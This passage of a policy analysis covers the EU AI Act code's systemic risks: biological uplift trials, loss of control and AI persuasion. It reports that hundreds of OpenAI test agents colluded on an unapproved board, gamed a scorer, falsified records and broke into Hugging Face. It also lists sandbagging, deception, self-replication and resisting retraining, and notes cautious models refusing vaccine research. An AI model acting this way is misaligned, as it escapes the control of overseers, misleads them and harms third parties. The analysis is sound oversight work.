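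The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with current models, but nobody appears to have published such a result by early December 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes laboratory trials that are still in their early stages. Reflection has completed a small planning trial, in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but this trial can't establish that because it had no group working without a model. Reflection may still be right if every plan was poor, but the comparison only shows which model helps more.

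A large part of the problem is that laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and that a four-person team spent more than a year preparing it. Money is a smaller problem, because the trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology test questions. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quick tests can be trusted between trials. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so a worrying result would come too late for a model that anyone can already download.

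The code lists "human uplift studies" as one of several possible methods, but doesn't require a trial of this kind. It gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. This allows an eight-week laboratory trial, but a provider can also meet the minimum with much quicker tests.

Trials with experts are even rarer, though experts may be the more dangerous users. OpenAI reports that, over several rounds of experiments with a biosecurity company, GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. The procedure was harmless, and improving it does not show that the model would make an attacker more capable. But the result suggests that trials limited to novices could miss much of the help a model can provide.

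### Precaution and proof

Developers can't wait for perfect trials, so they set thresholds and decide which side of them a model falls on. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy.
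- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. The question, as MCNAIR puts it in an outside review, is whether a model lets a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts it would otherwise need.

OpenAI uses the level "High" for biology and chemistry as well as for cybersecurity. In July 2025 it applied that level to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and other software, and turned on the matching safeguards. It did so while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

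The wording of such findings is easy to skim over, but it carries most of the information:

| Model | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High, as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-1 "likely crossed" |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1; judged below CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models |
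| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as CB-1; judged below CB-2 |

"Could not rule out" means that the company still had doubts after testing. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reasonably used that finding to justify releasing Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, but the finding does not prove that Opus 4 helps people make weapons. "Likely crossed" is a stronger claim, based partly on signs that Mythos Preview could save even experts a lot of time. None of these findings shows that a novice has done the work with a model's help.

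Suppose a signatory sets a risk tier at doubling a novice's success rate. The laboratory trial's best estimate of 1.4 times is below that tier, but its uncertainty interval extends above it. The code requires the signatory to add a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and for improvements after testing, so it is safer to act as if the model has reached the tier, even though the trial doesn't prove that it has.

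Precautionary restrictions can also hinder legitimate research, because biologists working on vaccines ask many of the same questions as people with bad intentions, and a cautious model refuses both. Companies that act on precaution should therefore say in advance what evidence would lead them to relax these restrictions.

The thresholds can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks changes to company policies, records that Anthropic rewrote CB-2. The earlier wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams that include experts. Under the newer wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version looks harder to meet. It appeared in a May 2026 system card, and Mythos 5, the model that has come closest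 to the threshold so far, followed in June. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was still below CB-2. The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to check.

### Making the assessments comparable

The AI Office receives these assessments from every signatory and must decide whether they are adequate. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, identifies three gaps. Providers use different methods, baselines and formats. They mostly test the ordinary public version of a model. Outsiders can see little of how providers monitor and respond to worrying findings before and after release.

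Results measured against different baselines can be misleading. For example, one provider might report that novices did 1.5 times as well with its model as with the internet, while another reports that its model was no more helpful than a competitor's. If the competitor's model doubles novices' success rate relative to the internet, the second provider's model is the more dangerous of the two, even though its result sounds safer.

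GovAI makes nine recommendations, with five priorities:

- Test the versions that vetted users get through "trusted access" programmes.
- Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release.
- Report how well safeguards work against people trying to misuse the model.
- Tie each capability threshold to a named response.
- Report uplift in a standard format.

Signatories must already describe how they ran and scored their evaluations, compare scores with human results where possible, and outline the safeguards for each risk tier, but they don't have to use a common baseline or layout. A shared format would add little work for providers and make the reports much easier to compare, which is a strong argument for adopting it soon.

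The proposal on trusted access matters because a malicious insider or an honest mistake could do more damage under trusted access than on the public service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give vetted users access to more advanced capabilities, mainly so that legitimate science can go ahead. These users are less likely to be malicious, but they have the skill and equipment that novices lack.

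Measuring safeguards will be harder. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. A standard reporting form can't solve this until there is a standard test.

GovAI notes that some of its recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code. The Office may get comparable results sooner by testing models itself. If it runs the same tests on every model, it won't need to reconcile results from each company's own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological evaluations for the Office as part of a consortium that includes GovAI. GovAI therefore has some stake in more testing, but the gaps it describes are visible in the companies' own reports.

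### Biological design tools

Biological design tools, like chatbots, could help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers train these tools on data such as DNA or protein sequences, and scientists use them to propose new ones. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to write complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes a similar tool in chemistry, a drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, but also reports that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. Someone with the right skills would still have to make a virus or molecule designed this way before it could harm anyone.

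It is unclear whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to these tools. The criteria in the Commission's guidelines are how much computing power was used to train a model and whether it can generate language. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that ESM3, a large protein model, meets both, counting protein sequences as a kind of language. As a fallback, the article cites the guidelines' exception for models that are unusually general despite missing the usual criteria. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, also find the Act's wording ambiguous and conclude that applying the duties would be desirable.

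Their policy argument is stronger than their linguistic one. Article 3 requires a general-purpose model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and a model that handles many protein problems but can't write a letter or a program doesn't obviously do that. Even if it counts as general-purpose, it must still qualify as a model with systemic risk. The computing threshold suits these tools badly because a fairly small model trained on good biological data can be powerful in its field. The Commission would probably have to designate such a model individually.

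The code does cover the important case where a general-purpose model can operate a design tool for someone who doesn't understand it. It lists access to tools, "including other AI models/systems", among the sources of systemic risk, so the provider should test the model and the design tool together. The code doesn't cover experts who use the design tool directly, and they are the people best able to turn a design into something real.

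## Loss of control

Loss of control can begin with the model itself, even if its developers and users all mean well, whereas cyber offence and CBRN risks mostly begin with a person who wants to do harm and uses a model to help. In a real case in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test without anyone asking them to.

### The definition

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model means getting it to do what people ask, within the limits they set. Modifying it means changing how it behaves, usually through further training. Shutting it down means stopping every running copy.

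Because of the word "or", losing any one of these abilities counts as loss of control. The word "reliably" sets a demanding standard. If a company gives an agent 100,000 tasks a day, an agent that ignores its limits once in every 1,000 tasks will do so about 100 times a day.

The definition names eight factors that the risk may emerge from:

- **Misalignment with human intent or values.** The model pursues something other than what people asked for or would accept. Told to make a program pass its tests, it deletes the tests.
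- **Self-reasoning.** The model can reason about itself and its situation, and may work out that someone is testing it. Good behaviour in a test then says less about behaviour elsewhere.
- **Self-replication.** The model copies itself to other computers, so switching off one copy leaves the rest running.
- **Self-improvement.** The model increases its own abilities, and last month's safety tests no longer describe it.
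- **Deception.** The code's glossary defines this as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. One example is a model that does badly on purpose in a test.
- **Resistance to goal modification.** The model acts to keep its present aims when developers try to change them, for instance by behaving as if the retraining had worked.
- **Power-seeking.** The model acquires money, computing power or access beyond what its task needs, which makes it harder to stop.
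- **Autonomously creating or improving AI.** The model builds other models that people did not design and may not understand.

Most of these factors are dangerous mainly in combination. A model that can copy itself but never does so without permission poses little risk of this kind. A badly misaligned model that can't act outside a chat window is easy to switch off. A provider therefore has to test both what its model can do and what it tends to do, and consider the results together.

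### A risk that needs no attacker

Loss of control can occur without anyone doing anything dangerous other than running the model. The code's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risks both mention malicious actors, and harmful manipulation is usually carried out by someone seeking votes, money or influence. CBRN accidents don't require malice, but they still involve a person doing something dangerous with the model's help.

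This makes some common safeguards much less useful. A provider can reduce the risk of cyberattacks by checking who its customers are, refusing suspicious requests and closing the accounts of criminals. These measures don't help if the model departs from an honest customer's legitimate request.

Tests are less trustworthy when a model can recognise them, because it may then behave differently. The code therefore requires signatories to use evaluation methods that minimise deception by the model.

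The danger can also arise before release, when a model runs on its developer's own computers, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. The code's security rules therefore treat the model as a possible insider threat, in the same category as industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Signatories must keep models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that the models copy themselves to outside systems.

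### How much control people must lose

The code's definition has no minimum level of harm, so it covers any model that escapes reliable direction, from a coding assistant that edits a file its user told it to leave alone to a model that takes over a country's power grid. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found similar confusion in other definitions. Some include failures that already happen in ordinary products, while others cover only cases with no clear way to regain control, or only superintelligent AI.

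Apollo Research reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). It then proposed three degrees:

| Degree | Apollo Research's description | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the level of economic damage that US agencies use to mark a national-level event | An agent deletes a company's customer records |
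| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Copies of a model disrupt hospitals in several countries for weeks |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible: human extinction | Humanity dies out |

The examples are illustrations, but they show why a regulator should not treat the three degrees alike. A rule strict enough for the third row would shut down most useful agents if it applied to the first, while a rule suited to the first would be far too weak for the third. Apollo Research wants laws to distinguish the degrees for this reason. Signatories to the code could do so by setting a separate risk tier for each.

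The scale has a gap between its top two degrees, bounded and strict. If a group of AI systems permanently took over the world's governments but left people alive, the loss of control wouldn't be bounded, because nobody could contain the damage, or strict, because humanity would survive. A provider using the scale should classify such a case as strict, since people could never correct it.

Apollo Research also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access for a single trigger to cause bounded or strict loss of control. People may create this state deliberately by giving capable systems more and more access to save money, or a system may extend its own access. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. The concept is useful because a provider can look for the state before harm occurs.

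To prevent loss of control, Apollo Research would restrict the settings in which people use a model, the tools it has and the permissions it holds. It argues that methods based on capabilities are not yet mature enough to support systematic rules. An agent that arranges meetings, for example, needs to read a calendar but doesn't need to delete emails, and its owner can remove that permission without knowing how capable the model is. The code includes tools and human oversight among the sources of risk, but it bases risk tiers on capabilities. For loss of control, a provider should add conditions on what the model can access, because its permissions may determine whether it is dangerous.

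### Automated AI research

The first draft had a separate entry on automated AI research, which the final code covers mainly as the last of the eight factors in loss of control.

The change makes the risk easier to assess. A provider would struggle to estimate the severity of research itself, but it can ask whether staff will still be able to check what the models build. Suppose agents propose 50 changes a day to the way a company trains its next model, and staff have time to review only five properly. They approve the other 45 based largely on the agents' own reports. If one of those changes makes the next model more likely to ignore its limits, staff may find out only when that model is already helping to train its successor.

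Apollo Research similarly lists AI research as a high-stakes setting, alongside critical infrastructure and the military. In June 2026 it published a map of the routes by which automated research could lead to loss of control.

The code does not require signatories to assess the acceleration of AI research as a risk in itself. Acceleration matters even under full supervision, because it gives everyone else less time to prepare. An eight-week laboratory trial takes up about 15% of the time between generations of models if a new one arrives every 12 months, but about 60% if one arrives every three months. The code addresses acceleration only indirectly. Signatories must forecast when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far, and faster research brings that date forward.

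Companies' own policies have kept more of this concern. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" meant fully automated research. One sign would be making a whole model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. One criterion in Anthropic's 2025 policy was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely.

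These thresholds measure how much research AI models do, or how fast the research goes. A company could cross one while its staff remain in full control, and agents can ignore their limits long before they can do a researcher's job. The thresholds are useful warnings that supervision is about to get harder, but a provider that uses them as its only tiers for loss of control will miss failures like the ones in 2026.

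### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its models could hack, using tens of thousands of agents that it intended to work in isolation from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% joined in.

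Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. They looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined it because it might help the group, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

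According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent this:

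- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut that service down.
- **7 July:** It resumed the tests with new protections. Agents were in contact again the next day.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
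- **19 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity. It told Hugging Face the next day.

Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company running the agents therefore did not know for about a week what they had done.

The independent investigation is fairly strong evidence of what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They focused on 7–13 July, left out the earlier incidents in training, and did not verify OpenAI's account.

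In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes these to a set-up mistake that left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. That makes them weaker examples of loss of control, because a model that attacks a real target during a hacking exercise may be following its instructions.

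In the second case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that nothing was stolen and that nobody has shown any measurable harm.

Third, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs contained at least one. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's three incidents in 140,000 runs, since an unsanctioned action may be far less serious than a break-in. But it suggests that small departures from instructions are much more common than break-ins.

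### Cyber offence, loss of control or both

To classify the Hugging Face case, one can check each part of the two definitions:

| Part of the definition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: people can't reliably direct the model | Hundreds of agents left their test and attacked another company | Yes |
| Loss of control: people can't reliably modify it | Neither report describes a failed attempt to retrain it | No evidence |
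| Loss of control: people can't reliably shut it down | Nobody tried to stop the agents while the attack was under way | Untested |
| Cyber offence: the attack is sophisticated | Agents divided up the work and gained deep access over several days | Yes |
| Cyber offence: the attack is large-scale | About 700 attackers, but mainly one victim | Arguable |

Losing the ability to direct the models is enough to count as loss of control. Several of the eight factors are also present, most clearly misalignment with human intent. The evidence of deception is weaker. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of records, but only on a small scale and, as far as the reasoning shows, to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

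The case is also evidence of cyber offence. The definition of that risk includes helping malicious people but doesn't require it, and it covers the capability these agents demonstrated. The argument about scale matters little, because agents that attacked one company could presumably have attacked several.

Signatories should therefore count such an event under both headings. A provider that recorded it only as cyber offence might respond by limiting which customers can use the model, which would not have stopped a test run by the provider's own staff. If the provider recorded it only as loss of control, it might overlook the chance that criminals will organise agents in the same way, one of the lessons in OpenAI's report.

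The break-in was probably a deviation on Apollo Research's scale. It harmed one company, which rebuilt the affected systems, and the damage seems to have been far below the national level.

The code refers to control of "a model", but this attack came from hundreds of agents running on two models, and together the agents did things that one agent probably could not have done. The code names collusion as a source of risk, but a provider that tests agents one at a time would still miss what they can do together. In January 2026, Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* found the same problem in the Commission's draft guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems, which assumed a single agent and a single failure.

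### Whether a model under test counts

OpenAI describes the model behind most of the attack as a research prototype that it never intended to release. The main reason to doubt that the Act applies is its exemption for research and development, but that exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

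The official's reading fits the law's purpose better than its wording. The exception for real-world testing seems to be written for trials that a company plans, and OpenAI planned an isolated trial. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that the Act never applies to a model they keep in-house. Until the Commission or a court decides, a provider would be unwise to rely on either reading.

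The argument is much easier to make for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by July, Article 55 applied to it. The code treats a version with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so Article 55 would still apply if OpenAI switched them off for a test. According to OpenAI, agents running on each model executed commands at Hugging Face. The duties would then cover the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, whatever the status of the prototype.

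That would be luck, because the next group of agents may all run on an unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that the July incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Whether it was a serious incident

If the Act does apply, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. The code gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks, and the break-in easily fits that description. The five days start when the signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI reached that point on 20 July.

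The company met at least part of this duty. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public on 21 July. It is less clear whether the briefing counted as a report, because a first report must include details such as the resulting harm and the chain of events.

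This was probably a serious incident, but the provider could argue otherwise. The code's glossary gives priority to the Act's own definitions, and Article 3(49) requires one of the harms on its list, which doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The first two kinds of harm don't apply, because nobody died and Hugging Face could repair its systems. Serious harm to property is the most plausible of the rest, given the copied private code and the servers that the company had to rebuild. The agents' use of other people's login details might also breach data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right.

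The wiki case is harder because agents did something nobody wanted but caused no measurable harm, and The Next Web points out that no reporting deadline obviously applies to such an event. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The event would probably count as a "near miss" under the code, meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they look for risks and may have to review their safety framework because of them, but near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

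A definition based on harm works badly for loss of control, though it works reasonably well for chemical accidents, because a leak that hurts nobody is usually a smaller leak. Agents that escape their limits and do nothing harmful may be just as far out of control as agents that cause a disaster, and the two may differ only in their goals. The AI Office could fix much of this problem by asking signatories to report any case in which agents leave a test environment without permission, even if nobody is harmed. The same rule should cover unreleased models if the Act allows it.

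The five-day period has a related weakness, because it starts only when the provider knows. A company that has lost track of its agents may be the last to find out, as OpenAI was in July.

### Contrived tests and real servers

Sceptics have long objected that concern about loss of control rests on speculation, or on tests that researchers design to make models misbehave. Hugging Face itself had called loss of control close to science fiction. Sceptics still have some reasonable arguments after the July incident.

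On one view, the incidents call for better computer security rather than a special category of risk. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, switched off safeguards and, by mistake, set impossible tasks. It says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The agents also showed no sign of pursuing a goal beyond passing the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and described it as fairly cautious. People also made ordinary mistakes, failing to respond properly to an early alert and, in Anthropic's case, connecting a test to the internet.

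But the code's definition doesn't depend on a model's ultimate goal. An agent that attacks a company to get a better test score is outside its developer's direction, just as it would be if it were seeking power. The agents' reasoning is also evidence that they hadn't merely misunderstood the rules.

Although the test was artificial, its conditions were not very unusual, and the servers belonged to a real company. Developers have to test models without safeguards to find out what they can do, and the code requires developers to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Impossible tasks will also keep appearing by accident when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

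Loss of control is still a problem when human error contributes to it, because control isn't reliable if it depends on nobody ever misconfiguring a network or misjudging an alert. Better security would certainly have helped, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think it won't be enough as agents become more capable. OpenAI's claim about its public safeguards may be right, but the outside investigators did not check it.

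The sceptics have a stronger case about the worst outcomes. No agent in the July incident is known to have copied itself to escape deletion or resisted an attempt to switch it off. Whether any would have is unknown, because the attack was over before OpenAI noticed it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, which is fair, and perhaps the last, which is a guess about models that don't exist yet.

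There is now good evidence about deviations but still little about anything worse. A provider can estimate how often its agents exceed their limits by running them many times and counting the cases, as AISI did. For bounded or strict loss of control, it has to rely on scenarios, and it should also run drills in which staff try to stop a large group of agents partway through a task.

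## Disinformation and harmful manipulation

Much of the activity behind harmful manipulation, the last of the four specified risks, is ordinary and legal. Political parties, charities and advertisers all try to change people's minds, and many now use AI models to do it. Normal uses are seldom hard to tell from dangerous ones in the case of nerve agents, but for manipulation the drafters had to separate dangerous influence from normal influence.

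### From false content to distorted decisions

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* grouped persuasion, manipulation, disinformation (false content spread on purpose) and misinformation (false content spread by mistake) under one heading. Besides harm to elections and the media, its examples included the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". A chatbot that gave everyone the same shallow summary of a war might have fallen under this heading, even if nobody meant to influence anyone.

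The entry in the final code covers deliberate influence. False content and a model's tendency to produce misinformation now appear only among the general examples and sources of risk.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put real voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, such as about a deadline. Anthropic objected that some of its model's safeguards may have been off during the tests, but the researchers said they got comparable results when they checked the ordinary web version.

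A voter who misses a registration deadline because a model gave the wrong date loses their vote whether or not anyone planned the error. But an unplanned error isn't harmful manipulation as the code defines it, so each provider decides for itself whether such errors add up to a systemic risk to democratic processes.

### The definition

Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The definition has these parts:

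- **Enabling.** As with cyber offence, the manipulator can be someone other than the model or its provider.
- **Strategic.** Somebody is pursuing an aim. It could be a party, a foreign government or, presumably, the model itself if it tried to talk its overseers into something.
- **Distortion.** Influence alone is not enough, but the code doesn't explain when a change of mind becomes a distortion.
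- **Behaviour or beliefs.** Either will do. A campaign that gets a party's supporters to stay at home on polling day counts even if their opinions don't change.
- **Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.** A million voters qualify, and so might one central banker who sets interest rates. A single pensioner whom a scammer talks out of her savings does not.
- **Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.** Because of the word "or", a campaign can qualify without telling any lies, provided that it still distorts what people believe or do.

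A model contributes if it significantly enhances these abilities, "particularly" in multi-turn conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. Those two features make a case more serious, but neither is required. The definition also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as targeting people because of a disability. It again gives no figure or baseline for "significantly".

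### A fabricated story before an election

Suppose a group wants to defeat a candidate in a country with 10 million voters, so it fakes a leaked plan to close rural hospitals. At first it uses a model to write 200 fake news articles and 50,000 social media posts, all telling the same story.

Later the model sets up accounts posing as local nurses and starts private conversations. It asks what each person worries about and answers their objections. A farmer hears about ambulance times, and a pregnant woman hears about the maternity ward.

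| Part of the definition | Generic posts | Personalised conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic distortion | Yes, the group invented the story to change votes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Large population | Yes, if the posts spread | Only if the group can start a great many conversations |
| Means | Deception | Deception, persuasion and personalised targeting |
| Influence that people can't detect | Partly, since readers don't know who wrote the posts | Yes, since people think they are talking to a nurse |
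| Significant enhancement | Doubtful, because people and older models can write such posts | More likely, because one person can't hold thousands of conversations at once |

The conversations fit the definition better, and there is evidence that they also persuade each person they reach more effectively. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

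Personalisation had a much smaller effect. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 percentage points on average, so the farmer's tailored version may work hardly any better than a standard conversation. However, the models had only people's stated opinions and some basic facts such as age and party, and a group with access to someone's private messages would know far more.

The generic posts could still do more damage overall. If the posts reach 2 million people and the conversations reach 20,000, each conversation would have to be 100 times as effective as a post to do as much total damage. The provider should write scenarios for both the posts and the conversations.

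### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive frontier models and skilled people are. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

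| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and tried again, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

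The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and false claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

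In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. This shows that a model can change what people do as well as what they say they think, though the experiment involved very little money.

Methods that change people's opinions don't necessarily get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions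 and the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition.

The code covers both behaviour and beliefs, so a provider that tests only whether its model changes opinions could miss the risk that it changes behaviour. In the hospital example, the group may gain more by getting its own supporters to vote than by changing anyone's mind.

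### From a paid survey to an electorate

These experiments measure the effect of a conversation on someone who has already agreed to have it. The effect on an election also depends on how many people the campaign reaches, how long the effect lasts and what opposing campaigns do.

In the expert comparison, researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

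Experiments during real election campaigns found effects that varied in size by country. *Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots* (2025) describes one with more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* adds that about one person in ten in those two countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, warned that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

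If the group behind the hospital story got 200,000 people to talk to its fake nurses, those rates would mean that 8,000 to 20,000 people changed how they intended to vote, or 0.08% to 0.2% of all voters. That could decide a very close election but not an ordinary one. The estimate assumes that 200,000 people would have a serious conversation with a stranger without pay, whereas the participants in the experiments were paid. The effect fades, but the group can limit that loss by waiting until the last week before the election.

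Studies closer to real voting have found small effects, but none of them tested this kind of campaign:

- Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot with official information about the referendums of November 2024. It helped them answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted.
- Macdonald (2026) reports similar results for a Canadian chatbot that explains party positions. It improved people's understanding, with little effect on which party they preferred.
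- Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* gives a benchmark without AI. Text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points.

The two chatbots were meant to inform people, so it's unsurprising that they changed few votes. A closer test may come from Brazil, where the University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a field experiment with AI conversations on WhatsApp during the October 2026 elections. However, the experiment aims to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and no results appear to be out yet. Nobody seems to have published a study that used a chatbot to try to win votes in a real campaign and then checked official records of who had voted.

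Voters may also go to chatbots on their own, in which case manipulators would not have to find a way to reach them. In an October 2026 Pew survey cited by Asharq Al-Awsat, only 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections.

### What platforms and labels can do

The Digital Services Act deals with how content spreads. Article 34 of that act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess four groups of systemic risks:

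- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Platforms must consider how their recommendation algorithms and advertising affect these risks, and whether people are abusing the service with fake accounts or automation, and then reduce the risks. These duties suit the generic version of the hospital campaign, because a platform can see thousands of new accounts posting the same story and stop recommending it. The model's provider may have seen only a few hundred requests for articles and posts about hospitals.

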